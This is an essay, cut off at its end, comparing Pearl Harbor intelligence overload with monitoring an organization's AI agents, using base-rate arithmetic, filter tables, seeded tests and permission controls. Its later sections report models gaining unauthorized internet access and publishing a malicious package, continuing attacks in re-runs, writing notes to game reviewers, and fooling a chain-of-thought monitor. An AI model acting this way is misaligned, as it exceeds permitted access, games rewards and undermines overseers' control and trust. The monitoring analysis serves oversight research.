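# Do the Lessons of Intelligence Overload Apply to Overseeing an Organization's Own AI Agents?

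## What intelligence overload is, and what an AI-run organization produces

Intelligence overload occurs when an intelligence service receives material faster than its staff can examine it. An overloaded service may fail to foresee an attack even though it holds reports that would have warned it, because those reports are mixed in with thousands of others that lead nowhere. The standard example is the Japanese attack on the American naval base at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on December 7, 1941, which killed more than 2,400 people.

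Companies that use AI agents now pile up records in much the same way. An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In an AI-run organization, agents do most of the work and a few people direct them. The principal is the person or organization that deploys the agents and answers for what they do. A principal has to find out whether any agent has done something dangerous, and most of the evidence is in records that nobody has time to read.

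So far this looks like the problem analysts faced in 1941. But a principal deploys its agents, chooses what they record, and can question them or shut them down. The United States had no such control over the Japanese fleet. The question is how much of what intelligence services learned about overload still applies when the overseer has that control.

### Signals and noise before Pearl Harbor

The vocabulary for the problem comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a military analyst at RAND, an American research institute. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she set out to explain how a government with so many warnings could be so unprepared. She used "signals" for the items that bore on the coming attack and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading items around them. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) summarizes her theory as the Americans' failure to see the signals amid the noise.

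The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* describes several signals that the United States had before the attack. American codebreakers cracked PURPLE, a Japanese diplomatic code, in the summer of 1940 and read the diplomats' messages under a program code-named MAGIC. In January 1941, the American ambassador in Tokyo, Joseph Grew, passed on a report from the Peruvian minister there that Japan planned a surprise mass attack on Pearl Harbor if trouble came with the United States. Days before the attack, naval intelligence officers in Hawaii told Admiral Husband Kimmel, commander of the Pacific Fleet, that they did not know exactly where four Japanese aircraft carriers were.

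This information arrived alongside other intelligence. Washington was worried mostly about Europe, and its reports on Japan conflicted. Some of the noise Wohlstetter describes pointed to a Japanese attack on Siberia, and some to a drive southward. The political scientist Amy Zegart, in a video for the Hoover Institution, adds that there were multiple false alarms about Pearl Harbor itself. The information was also divided among agencies. Grew's cables went to the State Department, while the Army and Navy handled the intercepts. Security rules kept the decoded messages from people who could have used them. No organization had the job of putting everything together, which led to the creation of the Central Intelligence Agency.

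False alarms wasted hours, and each one also gave its recipients a reason to expect that the next would be false. Wohlstetter (1965), in *Cuba and Pearl Harbor*, gave the example of Kimmel's staff, who in the week before the attack had checked seven reports of submarines near the harbor and found them all false. On the morning of the attack, about an hour before the planes arrived, the destroyer *Ward* reported firing on a submarine at the harbor entrance. Kimmel waited for confirmation, which was reasonable given the earlier false reports, but it was the wrong decision.

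Japanese secrecy made matters worse by keeping some signals from American analysts altogether. The Japanese army and navy each had their own codes, separate from the Foreign Ministry's, and the navy changed its codes several times in the months before the attack. The task force also crossed the Pacific under strict radio silence. Analysts who could read the diplomats' messages therefore could not necessarily read the fleet's. The museum's historian quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described intelligence as a game between hiders and finders in which the hiders usually have the easier job. American analysts had too much material but too little of the right kind, and writers still dispute whether to blame the volume or the failure to act on warnings that did get through.

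### Why a signal looks clear afterwards

In January 1941, Grew's cable was a rumor from a third country's diplomat, and the Americans had too few sources in Japan to check it. Today it reads as a plain warning. The missing carriers' silence was also ambiguous, since it fitted an attack on Hawaii, a fleet lying in home waters, or one on its way to cover an invasion in Southeast Asia. Wohlstetter argues that each item supports several explanations before an event, and that afterwards anyone can sort the relevant items from the irrelevant ones because they know the outcome.

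The way investigators work adds to the effect. They start from the disaster and search backward for its causes, so they collect the signals and leave most of the noise in the files. The US Army's official history, hosted online by ibiblio, gives an example. Congressional investigators thought the MAGIC intercepts showed an unmistakable threat to Pearl Harbor. The Army and Navy staffs had the same intercepts in 1941, but their planners sensed no special threat to the harbor or the fleet. The Army's historian attributes the difference to the investigators' reading the intercepts "in the light of after-events."

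The same thing will happen with agents. After an incident, someone will find the line in the records that pointed to it and ask why nobody noticed. But the only way to judge whether anybody could have noticed it is to look at everything else the reviewer had to get through that week.

### What agents record

The basic record is the transcript, the stored account of one agent's run. Suppose a programmer asks an agent why a program keeps crashing. The transcript will hold the request, every command the agent issued, what the computer returned, the agent's edits to the code, and its closing message to the programmer. If the principal keeps it, the transcript also holds the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. The programmer may read only the closing message, but if the agent did something it should not have, the evidence is probably in the middle of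 the transcript.

One agent can also hand parts of a job to others. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026) contains notes from an industry talk in which Clement Pang, a software entrepreneur, described six months of building a system to coordinate large numbers of agents. Pang's system organizes agents like a company, with specialists that each follow standing instructions. They work from a written specification that every agent can read, search and edit, and a map of tasks records which jobs must wait for others. Some agents only criticize, and a reviewing agent that never saw the earlier discussion regularly spots an option that the original agent missed. When an agent has run for a long time, a fresh one takes over after the two exchange what they know. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a smaller arrangement, in which nine agents worked in parallel,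 proposed and tested ideas, and shared their findings through a common forum.

When agents delegate work, no single transcript gives a reviewer the full account. An instruction may be in one record, the resulting action in another, and the reason for both in a shared document that several agents have since edited. The clues were similarly scattered among the State Department, the Army and the Navy, although the agents' principal at least owns all the files.

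### How many agents, and how many readers

The best public figures come from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published on September 17, 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports the main numbers. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic relies on filters, meaning any automated steps, rules or AI models that determine which of the agents' records a person sees.

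One automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. In August it analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human each week.

Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports that the later check flags one to two transcripts in every thousand. Together, the two reports imply a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people look at roughly one in every one to two million. Even at the low end of that range, Anthropic would need more than 20,000 full-time readers to spend one minute on each transcript. These totals are inferred from the company's own rounded numbers. Anthropic says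 it plans to let outside evaluators monitor metrics of this kind.

Models are also used to read transcripts outside safety work. For a study of how people use its coding agent, Anthropic had a model read the transcripts of about 400,000 sessions and checked the model's labels against telemetry, the data that the software records automatically.

Most organizations are nowhere near this scale. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) reports customer data from Nudge Security, a company that sells tools for tracking AI use. Among customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, and about 44 percent had more than ten. A diligent person might be able to read everything from seven agents doing modest tasks, but would often first have to work out which records belong to an agent, since many agents act through an employee's account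 and the logs show only the employee. For now, only the heaviest users face overload in the full sense, though the vendor's sample may not be typical of companies in general.

Agent use is growing quickly among the heaviest users, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, measures agent use by what it would cost at the company's public prices. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, up 62 percent from September. At the 90th percentile the figure was $23,000 a day, more than double the September figure. Cost is only a rough guide to how much text agents produce, but the records have probably grown too. The agents can also do more without help. OpenAI estimates that between March and October their success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent. When an agent finishes such a task alone, it leaves a record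 of work that no human watched. OpenAI says humans remain central to its research, so its research operation is not yet fully an AI-run organization.

### Four rates

Arguments about whether filters can cope with all this depend on four quantities that are easy to confuse. For example, suppose 10 of 100 transcripts contain a serious problem and the other 90 are harmless. If a filter flags 8 of the 10 bad transcripts and mistakenly flags 9 of the 90 harmless ones, a reviewer receives 17.

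| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all records that contain the serious problem | 10 of 100, or 10% |
| Detection rate | The share of serious problems that the filter or reviewer catches | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False-alarm rate | The share of harmless records that the filter flags | 9 of 90, or 10% |
| Precision | The share of flagged records that are real problems | 8 of 17, or about 47% |

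People most often confuse the detection rate with precision. The filter catches 80 percent of serious problems, but more than half of the items it sends this reviewer are harmless, so its precision is below 50 percent. Precision also depends on the base rate, and it falls steeply when serious problems are much rarer than one in ten.

A principal can measure precision by examining what the filter flagged. The base rate and the detection rate are much harder to measure, because both depend on the problems the filter missed, which nobody has examined.

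Intelligence analysts make a similar calculation. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises: Pearl Harbor Revisited* presents a formal model of an analyst who has seen some signals of an attack and must either alert a decision maker now or wait to learn more. She starts with prior probabilities, her estimates of how likely each scenario was before any signals arrived, and revises them as signals come in. For someone reviewing transcripts, the base rate serves as the prior because it indicates how much suspicion a record deserves before anyone opens it.

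### Three positions

There are three main answers to how far the lessons of intelligence overload apply to overseeing AI agents. Each combines arguments from different authors, few of whom would agree with all of it.

- **The lessons carry over.** Serious problems are rare among an enormous number of harmless records, so reviewers will drown in false alarms and miss what matters, much as analysts did before Pearl Harbor.
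- **Owning the agents changes the problem.** A principal decides what its agents record and can test, question and stop them, and no intelligence service ever had such powers over a foreign navy.
- **The closer comparison is a service's search for spies among its own staff.** The agents work inside the organization with legitimate access and may be able to tell when someone is checking on them, so the principal's powers over them help without settling the matter.

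## The case that the lessons carry over

People who hold this view accept that an organization has real power over its agents, but they argue that this power doesn't solve the hard part of oversight, which is finding the few serious problems in the agents' records. Reviewers have a fixed number of hours while the agents' output keeps growing, so what they learn depends on the filter that selects which records they read. Because serious problems are rare, most of the records the filter selects will be harmless.

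### Attention as the scarce resource

The claim about reviewers' time goes back to Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), he argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Readers therefore bear most of the cost of information. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints his suggestion to friends that they count their reading time as part of what a newspaper costs them. Similarly, an agent's transcript costs little to store but takes a long time to read.

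*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) quotes Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever world events picked up. The ministry replaced them with much faster printers, but apparently nobody asked whether the minister and his officials could read all the output. A principal who responds to a scare by making agents log more may likewise be adding records without checking whether anyone can read them.

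Simon's remedy was to filter information. He thought a new computer or office would ease the load on everyone else only if it took in more information than it gave out. A good information system, he thought, reduces the time a manager spends receiving information. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, applies the same idea to agents. A person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, so they have to choose which agents deserve scrutiny.

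At Anthropic, software already makes most of the decisions about what people review. A person sees only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that the company's after-the-fact check flags.

### The base-rate argument

Relying on a filter would matter less if the filter were nearly perfect, but a filter can look nearly perfect and still be close to useless. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), by the computer-security researcher Stefan Axelsson, showed this for software that searches a computer system's logs for break-ins.

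Axelsson starts with a medical test that is correct for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber sick people who test positive. Ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a result is the base-rate fallacy.

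The calculation is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

**precision = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)**

When serious problems are very rare, 1 − b is almost 1, and the false-alarm rate, f, mostly determines the denominator. For half the flags to be real, f has to be about as small as b × d. Improving the detection rate, d, helps little because it cannot exceed 1.

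Axelsson applied this to a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer. He assumed it produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate was 2 in 100,000. Even if the software caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70 percent at the same false-alarm rate lowers that share only to about 58 percent.

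He then compared this requirement with published test results. Several systems had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high. Others, mostly those that looked for known attack patterns, came close to the requirement, but in the largest set of tests detection rates fell sharply on attacks that were new to the systems. Axelsson left open whether the problem could be solved, writing that it would take as much work to prove that such software could never meet the standard as to prove that it could.

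### A worked example with agents

As an illustration, suppose an organization's agents produce 1,000,000 records a day, of which 10 contain a serious problem. A filter that most people would call good catches 98 percent of the records with a serious problem and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others.

On an average day, the monitor flags 9.8 of the 10 serious records and 1 percent of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 10,000. Its precision is therefore about 0.1 percent, since only 9.8 of the roughly 10,010 flagged records are serious. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flag and works an eight-hour day, the organization needs about 208 reviewers. Ten minutes is less than the 15 minutes per alert that *After the Breach* (2024), a paper on how companies respond to attacks, gives as an example of a security analyst's time budget.

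Serious problems are about 98 times as common in the records the filter flags as in the records overall. The reviewers are still overwhelmed, even though the filter holds back 99 percent of what it takes in and so easily meets Simon's condition.

Suppose the organization has five reviewers, who together can check 240 flags a day. If they pick flags at random, they will find a serious problem about once every four days, although ten occur every day. To check every flag, they would need a filter with a false-alarm rate of about 0.023 percent, more than 40 times lower than before. Even then, only about one flag in 24 would point to a real problem. Admiral Kimmel's staff faced a similar difficulty with the false submarine reports.

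Raising the threshold for a flag lowers the false-alarm rate of most filters but, as Axelsson points out, it also lowers the detection rate. Companies seem to accept this trade. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) calculates that typical published false-alarm rates, applied to one network's traffic in 2011, would require more than 37,000 analysts on every shift, which is more than any company employs. The same paper cites a survey in which 37 percent of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, or about 14 an hour, compared with the 442,000 false alarms an hour that its calculation predicts. The most likely explanation is that companies run their detectors at far stricter settings than researchers do. An organization may therefore not notice that it has too few reviewers, because its queue of flags is short and it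 never learns what the stricter setting missed.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules that trigger network alerts, found that better-designed rules cut analysts' workload at one security team without reducing coverage. But its results also suggest a conflict between broad rules, which people expect to catch more, and specific rules, which waste less time.

This argument depends on serious problems being rare. If one record in a hundred contained one, about half of the original filter's flags would be correct. The organization would find its problems easily but have far too many of them. If the agents' output doubles and the number of serious problems stays the same, precision halves. If both double, precision stays the same but the organization needs twice as many reviewers. Axelsson expected the first case, because faster computers would write more logs and the number of intruders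 was unlikely to grow as quickly.

### Who owns the records

The formula uses three rates, and the staffing estimate adds the number of records and the minutes per flag. Neither depends on whether the organization owns the agents it monitors, so the same figures would also give 208 reviewers if the records were intercepted Japanese cables.

Base rates were a problem for organizations monitoring their own computers long before anyone deployed AI agents. Axelsson's case shows this more strongly than any comparison with espionage, because his security officer was reading the installation's own logs. The organization owned the computers and could decide what they recorded. The threats he lists include insiders who abuse legitimate privileges, as well as outsiders.

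Ownership can still change the numbers in the formula, for instance by letting a principal reduce the volume of records, and those who think ownership matters rely on this. In the worked example, cutting volume alone to a level five reviewers could handle would mean removing nearly 98 percent of the harmless records before they reached the filter, without removing any serious ones. That may be possible where agents do repetitive work, but it is a lot to expect where nobody knows in advance what a serious problem will look like.

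### Security operations centers

Many companies have already faced this kind of overload in their security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computer systems and investigate alerts from its monitoring tools. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, warn that people who oversee agents face the same problem. They write that security analysts receive thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, that analysts routinely miss critical signals, and that 71 percent suffer burnout. Reviewing agents may be even harder. If a bank's agent turns away a new client, the reviewer needs to know enough about banking to tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one.

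The comparison is stronger than the figures used to support it. The burnout figure matches one from Tines' *Voice of the SOC Analyst* (2022), a survey of 468 American analysts by a company that sells automation software. That figure combines the 47.6 percent who felt very burned out with the 23.7 percent who felt somewhat burned out. In the same survey, 69 percent said they were very satisfied with their jobs. *How to tackle burnout at the source in the security operations center* (Hinchy, 2024), by Tines' chief executive, puts burnout at 63 percent, based on a later survey of 900 people.

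The "thousands of alerts" probably also come from a vendor. GlobeNewswire's *Research Reveals Significant Disconnect Between Security Operations Teams and the Effectiveness of Threat Detection Tools* (2023) carried the results of a survey by Vectra AI, which sells threat-detection software. The survey found an average of 4,484 alerts a day, 67 percent of which analysts could not deal with. Techzine's *AI does not save SOC teams from the signal-to-noise malaise* reports that the average in Vectra's surveys fell from 3,832 in 2024 to 2,992 in 2025, though respondents still left 63 percent of alerts unaddressed. Vectra benefits if the problem looks serious. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI use in security teams, puts the median organization at roughly 100 alerts a day and the largest at nearly 1,000. At ten minutes each, 100 alerts would keep about two people busy, which is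 not an overwhelming load.

The best evidence comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues examined 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. The center's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If each alert took ten minutes, nine people working eight hours could examine 432 a day, less than 2 percent of 24,000. From 2020, a system handled some of the alerts automatically.

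Only 0.01 percent of the alerts related to attacks that succeeded, which is a tenth of the precision in the worked example. But this figure depends heavily on which alerts count as real. At least another 27 percent came from attacks that failed. Someone guarding a public network may reasonably ignore failed attacks by outsiders, but a principal would want to know about an agent that tried to do something forbidden and failed. If failed attempts count, more than a quarter of the alerts would be real. The center also runs an open research network that outsiders attack constantly, so its mix of alerts may be a poor guide to those a company's own agents would produce.

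A further 49 percent were what analysts call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected the event it was looking for but the organization had a legitimate reason for it. Benign triggers are likely to be common with agents too. An agent that deletes a customer database looks alarming in the transcript, and the reviewer may need to call a manager to learn that the customer asked for it.

Even with these reservations, the security industry's experience supports the pessimists on one important point. Organizations have owned their networks and paid for better detection tools for decades, yet alert fatigue persists. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) concludes that Axelsson's constraint is still a primary driver of it.

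### What a second look changes

The worked example treats each record as unrelated to the others and checks it only once, but a real overseer can group related records, wait for more evidence, or run a second filter over whatever the first one flags.

Grouping saves work. One successful attack on the supercomputing center in November 2021 set off about 1,100 alerts, and a burst like that is easier to notice than a single alert. Yang and colleagues found that such unusual patterns could help separate true attacks from the rest. Axelsson had already done some grouping by treating every ten records as one event. That left 100,000 events a day but still only two intrusions, so the base rate stayed at 2 in 100,000. At one false alarm per thousand events, the security officer would see 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Grouping helps most when an incident leaves many traces, but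 an agent can do serious damage in a single step.

Waiting to respond to an alarm also carries risk. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyzes rules for how long a security team should wait before responding to a suspicious user. When few users are hackers, one alarm is weak evidence and several alarms about the same user are much stronger evidence, but the user remains active while the team waits. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

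The strongest reply is to add a second filter, which can greatly change the result. Suppose it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first and checks only the records that the first one flagged. A person sees a record only if both filters flag it. If their errors are independent, the second filter wrongly flags only 1 percent of the first one's 10,000 false alarms. If both filters tend to flag the same harmless records, the second removes far fewer false alarms. The table assumes throughout that the second filter flags 98 percent of the real problems it receives.

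| Share of the first filter's false alarms that the second repeats | Flags a day for people | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second filter | about 10,010 | 0.1% | 208 |
| 1% (independent errors) | about 110 | 8.8% | 2 to 3 |
| 2.3% | about 240 | 4% | 5 |
| 50% | about 5,010 | 0.2% | 104 |
| 100% | about 10,010 | 0.1% | 208 |

If the two filters' errors are independent, the five reviewers can do the job in half their time. But the errors have to be very nearly independent, because the reviewers fall behind once the second filter repeats more than about 2.3 percent of the first one's mistakes.

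There is reason to doubt that they would be, because both filters read the same transcript. If the harmless explanation is missing from it, both are likely to raise the alarm. In the case of the deleted database, no number of filters reading the same transcript would reveal the manager's phone call. A second filter does better if it has different information, such as the customer's original request.

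A second layer has worked very well in at least one company. Roelofs and co-authors (2024) tested a model that combined the weak signals from alerts at a business with more than 50,000 employees. It found all 592 attacks and raised only two false alarms, which is evidence against the idea that base rates make every filter fail. But the test could count only attacks that somebody had already identified, so it cannot show how the model would handle something new.

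A second check doesn't have to use much computing either. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing needed for one of its safety filters from 23 percent to about 1 percent by running a light check on everything and a heavier analysis only on what looked risky. This makes it practical to check every record, but we can't infer from it whether the two checks make the same mistakes or how well AI filters perform in practice.

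A second filter of this kind, however good, cannot recover what the first one missed. The first filter in the example misses one serious problem every five days, or 73 a year. If the two filters' errors are independent, the second mistakenly discards about 72 more. If both tend to overlook the same sort of problem, the second discards fewer, but the principal still doesn't know about the first 73.

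Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who commented on Simon's 1971 talk, thought filters needed some redundancy so that a single bottleneck could not eliminate relevant information. For agents, this would mean running two filters on all the records and showing a person anything that either one flagged. If the filters' errors were independent, both would miss about 4 serious problems in 10,000, instead of the 200 that one filter would miss alone. They would also produce nearly 20,000 false alarms a day, enough work for about 415 reviewers.

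## The case that owning the agents changes the problem

The worked example treats a million records a day as given. American analysts in 1941 had to think that way, but a principal does not. People who think ownership matters therefore regard intelligence work as a poor guide, since spy services developed their methods for watching people who hide from them and take no instructions from them. A principal can do several things that a service cannot do to its target:

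- choose what its agents record
- question an agent about what it did
- re-run an agent from the same starting point
- narrow an agent's permissions
- require a person's approval before an agent does anything irreversible
- slow or stop the work

The first two help only if the records are complete and the answers are reliable, and people dispute both. The other four don't require the principal to trust anything an agent says.

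In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write that an organization that governs all of its agents has "unilateral reach over the whole". They still list agents that work faster than people can review among the risks such an organization faces. They also warn that the organization may control less than it thinks. If a customer uses an agent to deal with a company's agent, the company depends on an agent that it cannot instruct or stop. The argument from ownership is therefore stronger for agents that work internally than for those that deal with the public.

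### Re-running an agent

An intelligence service sees each event once. An organization that has stored its agent's transcript can restart the agent from any point, change one detail, and see what happens. If it does this many times, it learns how often the agent behaves badly in that situation, which a single transcript cannot show.

Anthropic used this method after disclosing on July 30, 2026, that its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The model's instructions wrongly stated that it had no internet access, and in its chain of thought it repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. The transcript alone suggests an honest mistake, and Anthropic initially described the incidents as closer to operational failures.

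Re-running the model cast doubt on that explanation. Anthropic restarted it just before it committed to its plan and added evidence that the systems it could reach were real. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning acknowledged that they might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 percent of runs either way. If a mistaken belief had caused the behavior, correcting the belief should have reduced it. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route.

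A transcript can also make an agent look safer than it is. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognized that its target was real. When Anthropic re-ran the incident, the model continued the attack in most runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

The same method can test a safeguard before anyone relies on it. Anthropic inserted a reminder of which systems the task covered. Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 percent of runs when the reminder came directly before its next action, and in 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. A warning at the start of a long job may therefore have very little effect.

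These percentages are less certain than they look. Another model simulated the outside world's responses, and Anthropic used AI graders whose judgments its staff could not fully check. A restarted agent also inherits whatever it had already done wrong, which may make further bad behavior more likely. The method can explain a problem the principal has already found, but it is little help in finding one, because somebody has to know which transcript to re-run.

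### Seeded tests

A principal can estimate how much its reviewers miss by running a seeded test, in which it places known problems among real records and counts how many the reviewers catch. An intelligence service discovers some of the signals it missed after an attack, but it never learns the total. It could plant false reports to test its analysts, but it would have to guess what the enemy's real preparations look like. A principal can produce test cases with the same agents it oversees.

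The test works as follows:

1. The principal defines what counts as a serious problem.
2. It collects transcripts that contain one, either from past incidents or from agents that it has instructed or trained to misbehave in a sealed environment.
3. It mixes these into the ordinary flow without telling the reviewers, and keeps a separate list so that nobody responds to a fake emergency.
4. The filter and the reviewers work as usual. A seeded case counts as caught only if a reviewer reports it.
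5. The principal divides the number caught by the number seeded to estimate the detection rate.

The condition in the fourth step matters because a reviewer can misjudge a correct flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that some human reviewers dismissed correct flags as false positives. The flags concerned faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practice), which stayed in use longer than they should have.

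Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 40 seeded cases. The estimated detection rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 percent (Wilson method). If they caught 300 of 400, the interval would narrow to about 71 to 79 percent.

The principal can also use the detection rate to estimate how many problems it has not found. If reviewers confirm nine real problems in a month and catch 75 percent of such problems, there were probably about 12, of which they missed three. Using the ends of the detection rate's interval gives a total between 10 and 15, though this range doesn't account for chance variation in the nine confirmed problems. Dividing the total by the number of records gives an estimate of the base rate.

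All of this assumes that the seeded cases resemble the real ones. Suppose the reviewers catch 75 percent of problems that look like past incidents but only 10 percent of new kinds. If every seeded case copies a past incident, the test will show a catch rate of 75 percent. If half of the real problems are new, the true rate is 42.5 percent, well below the bottom of the interval. Seeding 4,000 cases instead of 40 would make the principal more confident in the estimate without correcting it.

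Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a serious limitation. Its tests before release did not show that its models would behave as badly as they did in the July incidents. It had never tested them on a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Afterwards, it replayed three of the incidents through its monitors, which is close to a seeded test. Its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, but Anthropic had built them in response to the incidents, so the result is weak evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar problem. Another new monitor, which reads the chain of thought after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated.

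Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. It first narrowed them to 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, then had Claude review those. The search found all four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as severe. These incidents served as an unplanned test of the search, but finding four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as about 51 percent. All four also came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they are a poor sample of what might go wrong elsewhere.

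Seeding too many cases at once can also distort the result. If a principal put 40 seeded cases into one day's records alongside ten real ones, four-fifths of the serious problems would be fake. Reviewers who find something every few minutes may look harder than they normally would. Adding one case a day for 40 days avoids this, but the principal waits longer for an answer.

More realistic cases would help most. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulations, the resulting model attacked systems outside its test environment. Anthropic was studying how training causes misbehavior, but transcripts from such a model could make better seeds than ones written by the filter's designers. They would still represent only the kinds of misbehavior that this training produces.

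### Permissions and approval

A principal doesn't need to detect actions its agents can't take. If an agent has permission to read a customer database but not to change it, nobody has to search its transcripts for deletions. Both companies narrowed their agents' permissions in 2026. Anthropic's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default, and fewer human and automated accounts have standing access to customer data. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent that creates other agents generally give them only some of its own permissions, because agents tend to assume that requests from other agents have been approved.

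Permissions do not always work as intended. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, a misconfiguration gave the model internet access although it had been told it had none. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The prohibition still applies if the technical barrier fails, whereas the statement about access becomes false and may make a model less likely to treat the systems it encounters as real.

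Some agents need permission to do things that cannot be undone. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* points out that agents act directly through digital tools, so their failures can cause financial loss or safety risks. A review the next day may explain a mistaken payment but not recover the money. One solution is to sort actions by risk. The agent takes reversible actions inside the organization without waiting, and each one is recorded. Actions that are irreversible or affect outsiders are checked first, and any that the check flags need a person's approval.

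Being able to stop an agent also changes how a reviewer should respond to an uncertain alarm. Admiral Kimmel waited for confirmation that the submarine was real. By contrast, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff who receive one of the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This default is workable because a mistaken pause wastes some computing time and delays a piece of research.

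OpenAI has since made stopping much faster. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central system that can halt a research job within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. Any job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe to run. If the system fails, it blocks all requests to the models until it works again. OpenAI was already using this fail-safe in frontier research and planned to extend it to the rest. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated monitor triggers the stop, and an agent can do a lot of damage while staff are still working out whether an alert is false.

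### Reviewing only the riskiest acts

In the worked example, 10 of the day's records contain a serious problem, and the organization has five reviewers but needs 208. If it restricts review to irreversible or external acts, and these appear in 2 percent of the records, the filter checks 20,000 records instead of a million. The benefit depends on how many of the 10 serious problems are in those 20,000 records, which the principal doesn't know. The table shows two possibilities.

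| What people review | Flags a day | Reviewers needed | Problems five reviewers find a day | Problems missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | about 10,010 | 208 | about 0.2 | about 9.8 |
| Risky acts only, if they include 8 of the 10 problems | about 210 | 4 to 5 | about 7.8 | about 2.2 |
| Risky acts only, if they include 4 of the 10 problems | about 205 | 4 to 5 | about 3.9 | about 6.1 |

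Even in the worse case, five reviewers find more than 15 times as many serious problems as they would by checking random flags from all the records. This is the best argument for the ownership view, because the volume falls as much as it needs to without a better filter or more staff. The existing filter is still necessary, since having a person approve all 20,000 risky acts at ten minutes each would require about 417 reviewers.

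The last two rows produce almost the same number of flags, so the principal cannot tell from the reviewers' workload which row it is in. Seeded cases cannot settle this, because the principal chooses where to put them. Spot-checking the other 980,000 records would not settle it either, because in the better case reviewers have time for only about 30 extra records a day. At that rate they would find one of the two problems that remain each day about once every 40 years. The spare time would be better spent on a stricter filter that passes on only the most suspicious of those records.

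Some unseen actions will be harmless until they accumulate. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. The notes had no irreversible or external effects, so a rule that covered only risky acts would have missed them. But they were a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, and Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the behavior.

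An organization can also put an act in the wrong category. Anthropic's first scan for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. The scan missed other transcripts in which a model had access, including the one containing the fourth incident. A company that reviews only external acts would make the same mistake if it wrongly believed that an agent had no external access. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits on agents depend on designers predicting how the agents will fail, so monitoring is needed for failures that nobody predicted. Light automated checks on the remaining records are therefore worth having, even if people read almost none of those records.

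### The pauses of 2026

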